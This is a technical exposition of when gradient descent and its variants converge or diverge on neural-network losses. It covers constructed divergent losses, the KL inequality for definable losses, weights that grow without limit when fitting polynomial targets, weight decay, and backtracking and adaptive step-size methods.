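For every schedule of this kind, Patel and Berahas constructed a loss with a single weight on which gradient descent diverges. Starting from x = 0, gradient descent visits the points 0, η₀, η₀ + η₁ and so on, and the slope at each of them is −1. Between consecutive points, the loss falls, rises and then starts to fall again, ending higher by half the length of the step. The weight and the loss both tend to infinity, while the gradient has size 1 at every step. With ηₜ = 1/(t + 1), the divergence is slow, and after a million steps the weight is about 14.4 and the loss about 7.2.

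The sharpness is zero at every visited point because the function is linear there. But along the segment to the next point, the curvature reaches 16/ηₜ, eight times the classical limit of 2/ηₜ. As the step sizes shrink, the run enters regions where the curvature is proportionally higher.

All sublevel sets of this loss are bounded, so the theorem for constant step sizes applies to it. When the loss is built for the schedule 1/(t + 1), gradient descent from x = 0 with any constant step size η below 1/8 converges to the bottom of the first dip, at x = 1/8. The schedule fails because its early steps are too long near the starting point, and by the time they shrink, the iterates have moved to regions where the steps must be even shorter.

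Patel and Berahas varied the construction in two ways. One variant adds long straight descents between the climbs. The loss then swings between values near zero and ever higher peaks, and the gradient again has size 1 at every step. In the other, the slope at each visited point is −1 divided by the sum of the step sizes so far. The gradient tends to zero, but the distances between the points still add up to infinity, and the loss grows without bound. Stopping this run once the gradient is small would therefore leave the loss high, and using a stricter threshold would increase the final loss.

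In *The Challenges of Optimization For Data Science*, Varner and Patel (2024) constructed similar failures for many other methods that never evaluate the loss. These include gradient descent with constant step sizes, Nesterov's accelerated gradient method and the Barzilai-Borwein method, which computes each step size from the latest changes in the weights and the gradient. Methods that check the loss before accepting a step can avoid this kind of divergence, but Varner and Patel found functions on which the number of checks per accepted step grows exponentially.

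Each of these losses is built for one method and one starting point. On the first loss, a run that starts slightly to the right of zero follows the divergent pattern only until ηₜ falls below 16 times the initial offset. The constructions prove that no general theorem can exclude divergence, but they don't show how common divergence is on neural network losses.

### A two-weight network that diverges

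The loss ½(uv − 1)² needs no special construction to defeat a shrinking schedule. For equal weights u = v = a, the update from before, a → a(1 − ηₜ(a² − 1)), gives this run from a = 3 with ηₜ = 1/(t + 1):

| t | ηₜ | Both weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| 1 | 1/2 | −21 | 96,800 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4,599 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 3 | 1/4 | −3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁴¹ |
| 4 | 1/5 | 8.5 × 10³⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹²³ |

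A short induction proves that the weights tend to infinity. Let q = ηₜ(a² − 1), which is 8 at the start of this run. Each step multiplies a by 1 − q. If q is at least 3, the step at least doubles the size of a, so a² − 1 grows at least fourfold. The step size falls by at most half, so q at least doubles and the argument applies again.

The induction requires only that each step size be at least half the previous one, so it covers the 1/√(t + 1) schedule and even one that halves the step size every time. Under any such schedule, gradient descent diverges from every start with u = v = a and a² ≥ 1 + 3/η₀. For η₀ = 0.001, this means a above 54.8. The boundary for a constant step size of 0.001 was 44.7, so shrinking the steps moves it outwards by less than a quarter.

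The weights also don't have to be exactly equal for gradient descent to diverge. Each step multiplies the sum u + v by 1 − ηₜ(uv − 1) and the difference u − v by 1 + ηₜ(uv − 1). Once ηₜ(uv − 1) is large, these factors have almost the same size, so a small difference remains small relative to the sum. From (3, 2.9), for example, the weights go to about (−19, −20) and then to about (3,900, 3,700). Unlike on the constructed losses, gradient descent on this loss diverges from a whole region of starting points.

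Weight decay does not prevent this divergence. With λ = 0.1 and a start at (3, 3), the first step takes both weights to −21.3 instead of −21, and the same induction applies. Yet weight decay does bound the sublevel set, where the norm of the weights is at most √(2f₀/λ) ≈ 25.7, and the theorem for constant step sizes guarantees convergence for every η below about 0.002. The schedule 1/(t + 1) first falls below that value at the 495th step, but by the fifth step the weights have exceeded the largest number that standard single-precision arithmetic can represent.

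### Stochastic gradients

Patel and Berahas adapted their method of proof from *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. That paper assumes that the step sizes have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite one, as with 1/(t + 1), and that the sampled gradients are correct on average. The mean square of the sampled gradients may grow at any rate with the weights, as long as it is bounded on each bounded region. Many earlier proofs assumed a global bound on the variance, which fails for the paper's network with four linear layers and a sigmoid output, where the variance is at least w⁴/16 at the weights (1, −1, w, w). Under the paper's weaker assumptions, with probability one, the loss converges and the gradient tends to zero whenever the weights stay bounded. The paper also states that every run either converges to a single point or has a weight norm that tends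 to infinity. The proof of this stronger statement has a gap, because it excludes infinitely many outward jumps longer than any fixed length but does not exclude many short steps that carry the weights back and forth. A further theorem shows that the loss stays finite even when the weights diverge, under an added condition on the noise and the curvature that the authors say they could not interpret. The two-weight network must violate this condition, because its loss diverges under the schedule 1/(t + 1) even without noise.

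Another way to prevent divergence is to divide every scheduled step size by a constant. Wu (2021), in *A Stochastic Gradient Descent Theorem and the Back-Propagation Algorithm*, proves that the weights stay bounded for a suitable constant, which may have to be large. The theorem yields a convergent variant of back-propagation, the standard procedure for computing a network's gradient and updating its weights, but the smaller steps may slow training.

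## Whether the weights settle at one point or grow without limit

Under the theorem of Patel and Berahas for shrinking step sizes, the weights may be unbounded, or they may stay bounded but drift forever along a connected set of stationary points. A mild assumption about the shape of the loss, which nearly all common networks satisfy, rules out the drift. The weights can still be unbounded, and on some training problems they must grow without limit for the loss to approach its lowest value.

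### Why a vanishing gradient does not stop the weights

Each step of gradient descent has length η‖∇f(wₜ)‖. The descent lemma bounds the sum of the squared gradient norms, so with a constant η it also bounds the sum of the squared step lengths. The weights converge if the sum of the step lengths is finite, but a bound on the sum of their squares does not guarantee that. For example, if the steps have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the squared lengths sum to about 1.64, but the total length is infinite.

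A run can travel an infinite distance inside a bounded region if it keeps turning. Gradient flow does this on the "Mexican hat" functions, where it spirals toward a circle. A straight line from the centre crosses the spiral valley infinitely many times, so the function rises and falls infinitely often along that line. The losses of common networks cannot oscillate this way.

### Definable functions

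Definability, a property from mathematical logic, excludes such oscillation. A function is definable if its graph belongs to an o-minimal structure, which is a collection of sets in the line, the plane and every higher dimension. The collection contains all sets described by polynomial equations and inequalities, and it is closed under finite unions and intersections, complements, products and projections. On the line, its only sets are finite unions of points and intervals. The sine function is not definable on the whole line, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points.

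Sums, products and compositions of functions definable in a structure are also definable in it, so a network's loss is definable if its activation function and error measure are. *SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) lists the logistic function, tanh, softplus, swish and GELU among the activations that qualify, and squared error, cross-entropy and the Huber loss among the error measures. GELU contains an integral of the bell curve, so it needs a larger structure than the one generated by the exponential function. ReLU is also definable, although it isn't differentiable at zero.

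A definable differentiable function has only finitely many critical values, which are the values it takes at stationary points, but it can have infinitely many stationary points. For example, the loss ½(uv − 1)² has its minimum value, zero, at every point on the hyperbola uv = 1.

### The KL inequality bounds the distance travelled

Let v be a critical value of the loss. On any bounded region, a definable differentiable loss satisfies

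ψ′(f(w) − v) · ‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ 1

at all points w where the loss is slightly above v. Here ψ is an increasing, concave function with ψ(0) = 0. This is the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz (KL) inequality. Łojasiewicz proved it for analytic functions, those that equal their Taylor series near every point, and Krzysztof Kurdyka extended it to definable functions in 1998. For analytic functions, ψ can be a power, and the inequality takes the form

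‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ C (f(w) − v)^α, with C > 0 and ½ ≤ α < 1

The PL inequality is the case α = ½ with v = f⋆. The KL inequality is weaker because it allows a flatter loss and lets v be the loss at a saddle or a poor local minimum, so it does not imply that a stationary point is a global minimum.

The function f(x) = x⁴ satisfies the KL inequality but not the PL inequality. Its slope has size 4|x|³, so the ratio of the squared slope to the loss is 16x², which tends to zero at the minimum, and the PL inequality fails. But 4|x|³ equals 4f(x)^(3/4), so the KL inequality holds with α = ¾ and ψ(s) = s^(1/4). Then ψ(f(x)) = |x|, which is the distance to the minimum. The function exp(−1/x²), with value 0 at x = 0, is so flat near 0 that no power of s works as ψ, but ψ(s) = 1/√(ln(1/s)) does, and again ψ(f(x)) = |x|.

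In more dimensions, the inequality means that the rescaled loss ψ(f(w) − v) has a slope of at least 1. Gradient flow then loses at least one unit of rescaled height for every unit of distance, and it has only a finite height to lose. For gradient descent, suppose that η is at most 1/β, where β is a Lipschitz constant for the gradient on the region containing the run. The descent lemma gives

f(wₜ) − f(wₜ₊₁) ≥ (η/2)‖∇f(wₜ)‖² = ½ ‖∇f(wₜ)‖ · ‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖

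Since ψ is concave, the drop in rescaled height is at least ψ′(f(wₜ) − v) times the drop in the loss. Combining this with the KL inequality gives

ψ(f(wₜ) − v) − ψ(f(wₜ₊₁) − v) ≥ ½ ‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖

Let v be the limit of the loss along the run, and let s be a step after which the loss is close enough to v for the inequality to hold. Adding up the later steps shows that the weights travel at most 2ψ(f(w_s) − v) after step s, so they converge to one point. For gradient descent on x⁴ starting from x = 1, the bound is 2 and the actual distance is 1.

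The argument covers any bounded run with a small enough constant step size. It also covers the schedules of Patel and Berahas when all weights share one step size, because ηₜ eventually falls below 1/β. Their theorem does not determine the set of limit points, but this argument implies that the set is a single point when the loss is definable.

Convergence can still be slow. *Semistability and asymptotics of geometric flows* (2026) gives the standard rates for gradient flow near a minimum of an analytic function with α above ½. After time t, the loss gap is at most a constant times t^(−1/(2α−1)), and the distance to the limit is at most a constant times t^(−(1−α)/(2α−1)). For x⁴, these bounds fall like t⁻² and t^(−1/2). Gradient descent on x⁴ with η = 0.01 takes about 125,000 steps to go from x = 1 to x = 0.01. With α = 0.95, the distance bound falls only like t^(−1/18), so reducing the bound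 by a factor of ten takes 10¹⁸ times as long. The exponent α of a deep network's loss is generally unknown.

### When gradient flow stays bounded, gradient descent can too

The KL argument starts from bounded weights. One way to obtain them is the theorem for bounded sublevel sets, but many networks have unbounded ones. Josz (2023), in *Global convergence of the gradient method for functions definable in o-minimal structures*, replaced that condition with one on gradient flow. He considered a definable loss with a locally Lipschitz gradient and proved that the following statements are equivalent:

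- every gradient flow path is bounded;
- for every start there is a limit on the step sizes below which gradient descent stays bounded;
- for every bounded set of starts there are one such limit and one finite bound on the distance that gradient descent travels.

If the step sizes also have an infinite sum, the weights converge to a stationary point.

The two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)² satisfies the condition. Along gradient flow, u² and v² change at the same rate, −2uv(uv − 1), so u² − v² stays constant. From (6, 0) it stays at 36. The loss never rises above its starting value of ½, so uv stays between 0 and 2. Hence

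u⁴ + v⁴ = (u² − v²)² + 2(uv)² ≤ 1,296 + 8

and neither weight ever exceeds 6.01 in size. Josz gives the same argument for matrix factorisation, where the loss is ‖XYᵀ − M‖² and the conserved quantity is XᵀX − YᵀY. He cites proofs that linear networks of any depth and some networks with sigmoid activations also have bounded flows.

The theorem needs its limit on the step size. From (7, 0), gradient flow is bounded, but gradient descent with η = 0.1 diverges because the largest usable step size there is 0.081. The theorem guarantees that a safe limit exists but does not give a practical value. One part of the proof keeps gradient descent within ε of gradient flow up to time t by using step sizes of at most 2εe^(−βt)/(Gβt), where G bounds the gradient norm on the region. With β = 10 and t = 5, the exponential factor alone is about 2 × 10⁻²².

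With a constant step size η, the finite distance also improves the rate at which the gradient shrinks. Over the second half of a run of T steps, the smallest gradient norm is at most about 2/(ηT) times the distance that the weights travel from step T/2 onwards. That distance tends to zero, so the smallest gradient norm shrinks faster than 1/T, written o(1/T), whereas the standard theorem guarantees only 1/√T. But the remaining distance can shrink arbitrarily slowly, so the o(1/T) rate can't be used to calculate in advance how many steps are needed to reach a given gradient norm.

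The proof relies on there being finitely many critical values. A path near a saddle may stay above the saddle's loss and converge, or it may drop below that loss. Josz shows that paths that start in a bounded set and drop below it eventually fall by at least a fixed amount. They can then never return to that critical value, so the proof can handle the critical values one at a time until none remain.

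If, in addition, the loss is twice continuously differentiable and every saddle has a direction of strictly negative curvature, then gradient descent with a small enough constant step size converges to a local minimum rather than a saddle from almost every start in a bounded set. The earlier theorem of this kind, in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, required a globally Lipschitz gradient. In matrix factorisation, every saddle is of this type and every local minimum is global. Gradient descent on a two-layer linear network of this form therefore converges to a global minimum from almost every start, not only from those near the origin.

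The assumption that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle fails at depth three. For example, the loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² has a saddle at the origin, where the Hessian is zero. For linear networks with three or more layers, the theorem therefore guarantees convergence to a stationary point, but that point could be a saddle of this kind.

### Momentum and Adam

In practice, training usually uses momentum or Adam. Momentum replaces the gradient in the update with a running average of past gradients. Adam also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, takes its square root, adds a small constant ε, and divides the update by the result. An averaged gradient can point uphill, so the loss may rise on some steps and the argument above does not apply directly.

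Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026), in *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, proved that every bounded run of the methods they study converges to a single stationary point. Their result for Adam covers full-batch training of fully connected networks with squared loss and an analytic activation function, such as softplus or GELU. The step size at step n must be of order n^(−ν), with ν above ¾ and at most 1. The framework also covers plain gradient descent and ten other variants, including Nesterov's method, RMSprop and AMSGrad.

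The theorem assumes, without proving it, that the weights stay bounded. Gradients are bounded on a bounded region, so this assumption also keeps Adam's divisor between ε and some fixed maximum, and the step sizes of different weights stay within a fixed ratio. Earlier convergence proofs for Adam under the KL inequality required the momentum average to cover more and more past gradients as the step sizes shrank, but Ibragimov and Jentzen allow the averaging parameters to stay constant.

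The guaranteed convergence rate is slow. After n steps, the gap between the loss and its limit is at most a constant divided by the sum 1 + 2^(−ν) + … + n^(−ν), and some power of the distance to the limit obeys the same bound. After a million steps, this sum is 14.4 for ν = 1 and about 75 for ν = 0.8. The theorem doesn't cover constant step sizes or the common schedule 1/√n. The limit may also be a saddle point.

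### ReLU networks

At a kink, where the gradient does not exist, a subgradient method uses an element of the Clarke subdifferential, which contains the limits of nearby gradients and all their weighted averages. In the earlier one-neuron example, the slope jumps from −1 to 1 at the minimum w = 0, so the subdifferential there is the interval between them. It contains zero, so the minimum counts as stationary. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) restates the main result for definable, locally Lipschitz losses. If the weights stay bounded and the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, the loss converges and every limit point of the weights is stationary, though the weights may still drift. In *On the diameter of subgradient sequences in o-minimal structures*, Lai and Song (2025) proved that bounded weights converge to one stationary point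 if the step sizes decrease like 1/t and the structure contains no function of one variable that grows faster than every polynomial. ReLU networks with squared loss meet this condition on the structure. The KL inequality alone does not guarantee convergence. Lai and Song cite an example by Rodolfo Ríos-Zertuche that satisfies a version of the inequality for functions with kinks, but on which the subgradient method with step sizes 1/(t + 1) oscillates forever.

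### Gradient flow converges or runs to infinity

Kranz and colleagues examined gradient flow without assuming bounded weights. They considered fully connected networks whose activation and error functions are definable and have locally Lipschitz gradients. On such a network, every gradient flow path does exactly one of two things:

- the weights converge to a stationary point;
- the weight norm tends to infinity while the loss converges to an asymptotic critical value, meaning a value that the loss approaches along some sequence of weights going to infinity on which ‖w‖·‖∇f(w)‖ tends to zero.

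The path cannot leave a bounded region and return to it infinitely often, because it would then have a limit point there, and by the KL inequality it would converge to that point.

Definability also implies that the loss has only finitely many critical and asymptotic critical values, so there is a gap between its infimum and the next such value. Once gradient flow brings the loss into that gap, the loss can only converge to the infimum. The theorem gives no formula for the width of the gap, so it does not show whether gradient flow from an ordinary random start will ever reach it.

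### Fitting a polynomial can require infinite weights

The same paper gives a class of problems on which gradient flow does diverge to infinity. The target is a polynomial of degree two or more, and the activation function is analytic, definable and non-polynomial, and grows at most linearly. Tanh, softplus and GELU meet these conditions. With a large enough network and dataset, the infimum of the loss is zero, but no finite weights attain it.

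A network of this kind grows at most linearly along any straight line, so it cannot equal a quadratic everywhere. It could still match the quadratic at every point of a finite dataset, but definability limits the number of isolated points where the two functions can agree, and the same limit holds for all weights. If the input is one-dimensional and the dataset has more distinct points than this limit, a perfect fit is impossible, because the analytic network would have to equal the quadratic on the whole line. With higher-dimensional inputs, a perfect fit is also impossible if there are enough points, for almost every choice of them.

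Two softplus neurons show why the loss can still come arbitrarily close to zero. To fit x² on the interval from −1 to 1, take the network

a·softplus(hx) + a·softplus(−hx) − 2a ln 2, with a = 4/h²

For small h, the Taylor series of softplus gives an output of about x² − h²x⁴/24. As h tends to zero, the error disappears but the outer weight a tends to infinity. The loss is half the mean squared error for inputs spread evenly over the interval, and the last column below shows its curvature in the direction of one inner weight.

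| Inner weight h | Outer weight a | Largest error | Curvature in one inner weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.039 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.00042 | 13,000 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 0.0000042 | 130 million |

Kranz and colleagues proved that a similar construction works for every polynomial if one hidden layer is wide enough. For a polynomial of degree n in m inputs with one output, that layer needs (n + m)!/(n! m!) − m neurons. Earlier layers must be at least as wide as the input. The formula gives 2 neurons for a quadratic in one input and 5,051 for a quadratic in 100 inputs.

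The earlier theorem implies that the loss must converge to zero if it falls below the width of the gap. No finite weights have zero loss, so the weight norm must then tend to infinity.

The same obstacle arises with other activations. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, note that the set of functions computed by networks with power activations is often not closed, so a sequence of networks can approach a function outside the set. For example, two neurons with cubic activation can compute ((x + hy)³ − x³)/(3h), which tends to x²y as h approaches 0, but no two such neurons can compute x²y exactly.

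With squared loss, a network with more neurons than examples can usually fit every example exactly, so a global minimum exists at finite weights and this divergence theorem does not apply. Many modern networks are large enough. With cross-entropy and labels of 0 or 1, however, the loss is positive for every finite output, as in logistic regression, so a network of any size cannot attain the infimum of zero.

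### ReLU and discontinuous targets

ReLU networks can avoid this kind of divergence. In *On the Existence of Global Minima and Convergence Analyses*, Jentzen and Riekert (2022) proved that the loss of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input has a global minimum for every Lipschitz continuous target. For deep ReLU networks, with a piecewise polynomial target and data density, they proved that every gradient flow path that does not diverge converges to a stationary point.

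The weights can grow without limit when the target function has a jump. Suppose the target is 0 on the left half of the interval from 0 to 1 and 1 on the right half. Two ReLU neurons can form a ramp of slope k at the jump, and the squared error integrated over the interval is 1/(3k), so a steeper ramp always fits better but no finite slope fits exactly. Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner proved in *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods* (2022) that for such a step target and at least two hidden neurons, every gradient flow path that starts with a low enough loss diverges. Their loss averages over the whole interval. On a finite dataset, a ramp that rises between the two examples on either side of the jump fits perfectly, so the weights need not grow without limit.

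### How the growth looks in training

Kranz and colleagues trained small networks on polynomial targets with one, two and four inputs. The networks had three hidden layers, with 10, 20 and 10 neurons for one input and twice as many for two or four inputs. For each of five activation functions, the average weight norm over twenty random starts grew while the average loss fell toward zero. They used ordinary random starts and did not check that the initial loss was inside the gap. Weight norms also grew when they trained networks to solve the heat equation and the Black-Scholes equation for option prices, and to classify handwritten digits.

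These runs used stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which the theorem does not cover. However, a finite run cannot distinguish growth without limit from slow progress toward a distant minimum. The authors describe the experiments as a proof of concept.

The theory predicts slow growth. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, gradient flow travels at most √(t(f(w₀) − f⋆)) by time t. A million steps with η = 0.01 correspond to t = 10,000, so from a starting gap of 1 the weights move at most 100 units. The loss keeps falling during this growth, unlike in the divergence caused by long steps.

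*On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck, November 2026) proves that the direction of the weights, w/‖w‖, converges even when the weights grow without limit. The result holds for every gradient flow path that exists for all time, provided the loss is continuously differentiable and definable. Kranz and colleagues had left this open for structures that contain the exponential function, which softplus and cross-entropy require. In logistic regression on one example x, every gradient is parallel to x, so the direction of the weights tends to x/‖x‖. The decisions of a linear classifier without a bias term depend only on the direction of its weights, so they can settle while the weights grow.

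The proof extends the idea behind the KL inequality. The loss alone falls too slowly to bound the total turning of the path, because its rate of decrease contains the square of the gradient. Do and colleagues therefore combine the loss and the distance from the origin into a bounded function that falls by at least as much as the path turns, apart from an error with a finite total. They developed the proof with extensive help from OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

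### Weight decay restores convergence

Weight decay makes every sublevel set of a non-negative loss bounded, so a global minimum always exists and gradient flow cannot diverge. Gradient descent with a small enough constant step size also keeps the weights bounded, and the KL inequality then implies that they converge to a single stationary point. This holds for any network whose loss is definable and has a locally Lipschitz gradient, whatever its width or data.

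Kranz and colleagues note that AdamW, a version of Adam with built-in weight decay, also prevents the weights from diverging. Adam limits the length of each update by dividing by the size of recent gradients, while weight decay pulls the weights toward zero more strongly as they grow.

The penalty also moves the minimum. In the softplus example, reducing the error by a factor of 100 makes the outer weights 100 times as large and their penalty 10,000 times as large. The minimum of the penalized loss therefore has some error, which disappears only as λ tends to zero.

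### Why the proof does not cover finite steps

Kranz and colleagues prove their theorem for gradient flow and say they could not extend it to gradient descent because they had no control over the Hessian. In the table for the softplus network, for example, the curvature in a single inner weight rises from 1.5 to 130 million as h falls from 1 to 0.01, so the classical limit on the step size falls from at most 1.3 to about 0.000000015. Any constant step size eventually exceeds the limit on this path. Gradient flow may reduce the loss along another path on which the curvature grows less, but the theorem does not establish whether it does.

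Part of the result by Gallon and colleagues does not require small steps. They proved that if no finite weights attain the infimum of the loss, then any sequence of weights whose loss tends to the infimum must diverge. Otherwise a subsequence would converge to finite weights, and by continuity the loss there would equal the infimum. Showing that the loss under gradient descent tends to the infimum would therefore be enough to prove that the weights diverge.

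As of November 2026, no one appears to have published such a proof for finite steps. The closest result is by Mu and Klabjan, who prove that the gradient becomes small without assuming that the weights stay bounded. Their theorem does not show whether the weights converge or the loss reaches its infimum. Kranz and colleagues suggest looking for a bound on the curvature that holds along the path of gradient flow, even if it fails elsewhere.

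## Choosing each step from the local curvature

On the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², the weights diverge to infinity from some starting points under both a constant step size and a shrinking schedule, because neither rule adjusts the step size when the loss rises. A method can instead choose each step size during the run, by testing the loss at the proposed weights or by estimating the curvature from gradients. Testing the loss gives a guarantee for every loss with a locally Lipschitz gradient, while most guarantees for curvature estimates require a convex loss.

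### Backtracking line search

Backtracking line search goes back to a 1966 paper by Larry Armijo. It tries a long step first and halves it until the loss falls by enough. The user picks a first trial value η̄ and a number c between 0 and 1, often 0.0001. At weights w with gradient g = ∇f(w), the search runs as follows:

1. Set η = η̄.
2. Compute the loss at w − ηg.
3. If f(w − ηg) ≤ f(w) − cη‖g‖², move to w − ηg. Otherwise halve η and go back to step 2.

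The inequality is Armijo's condition. A very short step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², and the condition requires at least a fraction c of that decrease.

The search always stops if the gradient is locally Lipschitz and not zero. Let β be a Lipschitz constant for the gradient on the ball around w with radius η̄‖g‖, which contains every trial point. By the descent lemma,

f(w − ηg) ≤ f(w) − η(1 − βη/2)‖g‖²

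so every trial with η ≤ 2(1 − c)/β satisfies the condition. After finitely many halvings η is that small. The accepted step size is therefore either η̄ or more than (1 − c)/β, and the user never needs to know β.

Every limit point of the run is stationary. Suppose instead the weights keep returning arbitrarily close to a point w⋆ where the gradient is not zero. Near w⋆, the gradient norm is at least half of ‖∇f(w⋆)‖, and a single Lipschitz constant covers all the trial points, so the accepted step sizes stay above some s > 0. Each visit then lowers the loss by at least (cs/4)‖∇f(w⋆)‖², so infinitely many visits would lower it without bound. But the loss never rises along the run, so by continuity it cannot fall below f(w⋆), which is a contradiction.

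For a definable loss, the KL inequality strengthens this result. Armijo's condition implies

f(wₜ) − f(wₜ₊₁) ≥ c ‖∇f(wₜ)‖ · ‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖

which is the inequality behind the earlier bound on the distance travelled, with c in place of ½. Once the run comes close enough to a limit point, too little loss remains for it to leave the neighbourhood again. The weights therefore either converge to one stationary point or tend to infinity. *Convergence to minima for the continuous version of Backtracking Gradient Descent* (2019) proves the same alternative for losses with at most countably many stationary points. The two-weight network does not meet that assumption, because its minima fill a hyperbola, but its loss is definable.

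### How many steps it takes

Adding up the drops gives

min ‖∇f(wₜ)‖² ≤ (f(w₀) − f⋆) / (c Σ ηₜ)

If the starting sublevel set is bounded, as it is with weight decay, the accepted step sizes have a positive lower bound and the usual 1/T rate follows. If the set is unbounded, the iterates may move into regions of ever higher curvature, where the accepted step sizes shrink towards zero. If the step sizes have a finite sum, the bound on the gradient norm does not tend to zero, and the argument gives no rate.

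For every loss that is bounded below and has a locally Lipschitz gradient, the smallest gradient norm so far tends to zero, even if the weights are unbounded. Suppose instead that the norm were at least ε at every step. The total distance travelled would then be at most (f(w₀) − f⋆)/(cε), so the weights would converge to a point. That point would have to be stationary, so the gradient would tend to zero, which contradicts the assumption. This rules out the behaviour in Patel and Berahas's example for shrinking schedules, where the gradient has norm 1 at every step.

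The distance bound also limits the number of steps if the growth of the curvature is known. Until the gradient norm first drops below ε, the run stays within (f(w₀) − f⋆)/(cε) of its start, and the highest curvature in that part of the sublevel set determines how short the steps can get. For the L-layer networks that Mu and Klabjan study, the curvature at bounded loss grows at most like the weight norm to the power 2L − 2. The number of steps is therefore at most a constant times 1/ε²ᴸ, compared with 1/ε² for a globally Lipschitz gradient. Mu and Klabjan's own rate, for step sizes computed from the weight norms, has the same exponent.

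### The two-weight network from (5, 5)

At u = v = 5, the loss is 288 and both components of the gradient are 120. Gradient descent with a constant step size of 0.1 diverges from here. A line search with η̄ = 0.1 first tries the same step, but rejects it because the loss at (−7, −7) is 1,152. The next trial, 0.05, reaches a minimum at (−1, −1), where the loss is zero, and the search accepts it with c = 0.0001.

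It is not the nearer minimum, however. The step jumps over the saddle at the origin to the other branch of the hyperbola. The settings of the search determine where the run ends:

| First trial η̄ | c | First accepted step size | End of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | Minimum at (−1, −1) |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | Minimum at (1, 1) |
| 1/12 | 0.0001 | 1/24 | Saddle at (0, 0) |

With c = 0.5, the condition rejects the jump to (−1, −1) because even a loss of zero is too high for such a long step. The run then approaches (1, 1) through (3.5, 3.5), (2.52, 2.52) and (1.85, 1.85), and the accepted step size doubles each time as the curvature falls. In the last row, the first trial lands on (−5, −5), where the loss is again 288, and the second lands on the saddle. In exact arithmetic the run stops there with a loss of ½.

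The sharpness at (5, 5) is 74, which gives a classical step-size limit of 2/74 ≈ 0.027. The accepted step size of 0.05 is almost twice that. Armijo's condition depends on the loss itself, so a step above the limit can satisfy it if the curvature falls along the way.

On this network, line search prevents divergence from any starting point. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(uv − 1)². Armijo's condition bounds the sum of η(uv − 1)²(u² + v²) over all steps, so these factors cannot make u² − v² grow without limit while the weights are large. The product uv is also bounded, because the loss is bounded. Both weights therefore stay bounded and converge to a single stationary point.

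### The cost of the trials

Each trial requires one evaluation of the loss, which in full-batch training means a forward pass over every training example but no backward pass. The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the curvature, because halving the step size allows for twice the curvature. For a gradient with global Lipschitz constant β, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a bound of order log β on the number of trials per step. In *Adaptive Gradient Descent without Descent*, Malitsky and Mishchenko (2019) found that on logistic regression a step with Armijo's search took about twice as much computation as a step of their own method, which needs no trials.

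If the gradient is only locally Lipschitz, the curvature can grow without limit, and the number of trials can grow with it. In Varner and Patel's example for Armijo's method, the number of evaluations reaches about 2ʲ by the jth accepted step. This requires the curvature to grow extremely fast. If a single step takes 1,000 halvings from η̄ = 1, the curvature along the rejected steps must reach about 10³⁰⁰.

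Networks with smooth activations cannot behave this way. Armijo's condition and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limit the distance travelled in T steps to √(η̄T(f(w₀) − f⋆)/c), so the weight norm grows at most like √T. If the curvature of an L-layer network grows like the weight norm to the power 2L − 2, doubling the number of steps adds at most about L − 1 halvings to each search, or seven more loss evaluations for eight layers.

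Some variants reduce the number of trials. *Adaptive Backtracking Line Search* (2024) replaces the fixed halving with a factor that depends on how badly the trial failed. Its proof that the gradient tends to zero assumes a single Lipschitz constant around the whole starting sublevel set, which the two-weight network does not have. *A Novel Gradient Methodology with Economical Objective Function Evaluations* (2023) argues for evaluating the loss only as often as needed to prevent divergence.

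### Estimating the curvature from past gradients

Malitsky and Mishchenko's method never evaluates the loss. It estimates the curvature from the last two gradients, which gradient descent has already computed:

ηₜ = min { √(1 + θₜ₋₁) · ηₜ₋₁ , ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖ / (2‖∇f(wₜ) − ∇f(wₜ₋₁)‖) }, where θₜ₋₁ = ηₜ₋₁/ηₜ₋₂

The first term limits how fast the step size may grow, and the second is half the inverse of the gradient's measured rate of change. On a straight slope the gradient does not change, so only the first term applies, and the growth factor approaches 1.618, the solution of θ = √(1 + θ). A later version by the same authors, restated in *Adaptive Linesearch-Free Prox-Linear Method for Convex Composite Optimization* (2026), replaces the 2 in the second term's denominator with √2, which allows steps up to 41% longer.

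For a convex loss with a locally Lipschitz gradient and a minimiser w⋆, Malitsky and Mishchenko proved that the weights converge to a minimiser. The loss may rise on some steps, but the following quantity never does:

‖wₜ₊₁ − w⋆‖² + ½‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖² + 2ηₜ(1 + θₜ)(f(wₜ) − f⋆)

This keeps the weights bounded, and the proof up to this point assumes no limit on the curvature. The gradient therefore has a Lipschitz constant β on the bounded region that contains the iterates, so the step sizes never fall below 1/(2β). After T steps, the loss at a weighted average of the iterates exceeds its minimum by at most Dβ/T, where D depends on the starting point.

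The proof uses convexity twice, so it does not cover neural network losses, which are not convex, but the method can still work on them. On the two-weight network, started at (5, 5) with a tiny first step, the second step size is 0.0068, which moves both weights to 4.19. The next step moves them to 3.63, and the method converges to (1, 1). Malitsky and Mishchenko also tested it on matrix factorisation with the MovieLens 100K film ratings, where the loss is not convex and has no global β. Their method needed no tuning, while ordinary gradient descent failed to converge when they doubled its tuned step size.

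No general guarantee of this kind can hold for nonconvex losses with a locally Lipschitz gradient. The loss can have slope −1 at every point the run visits but rise between those points, as in the construction of Patel and Berahas. The measured change in the gradient is then always zero, so the steps keep growing while the loss climbs. Varner and Patel's list of methods that can diverge also includes one that approximates the Lipschitz constant.

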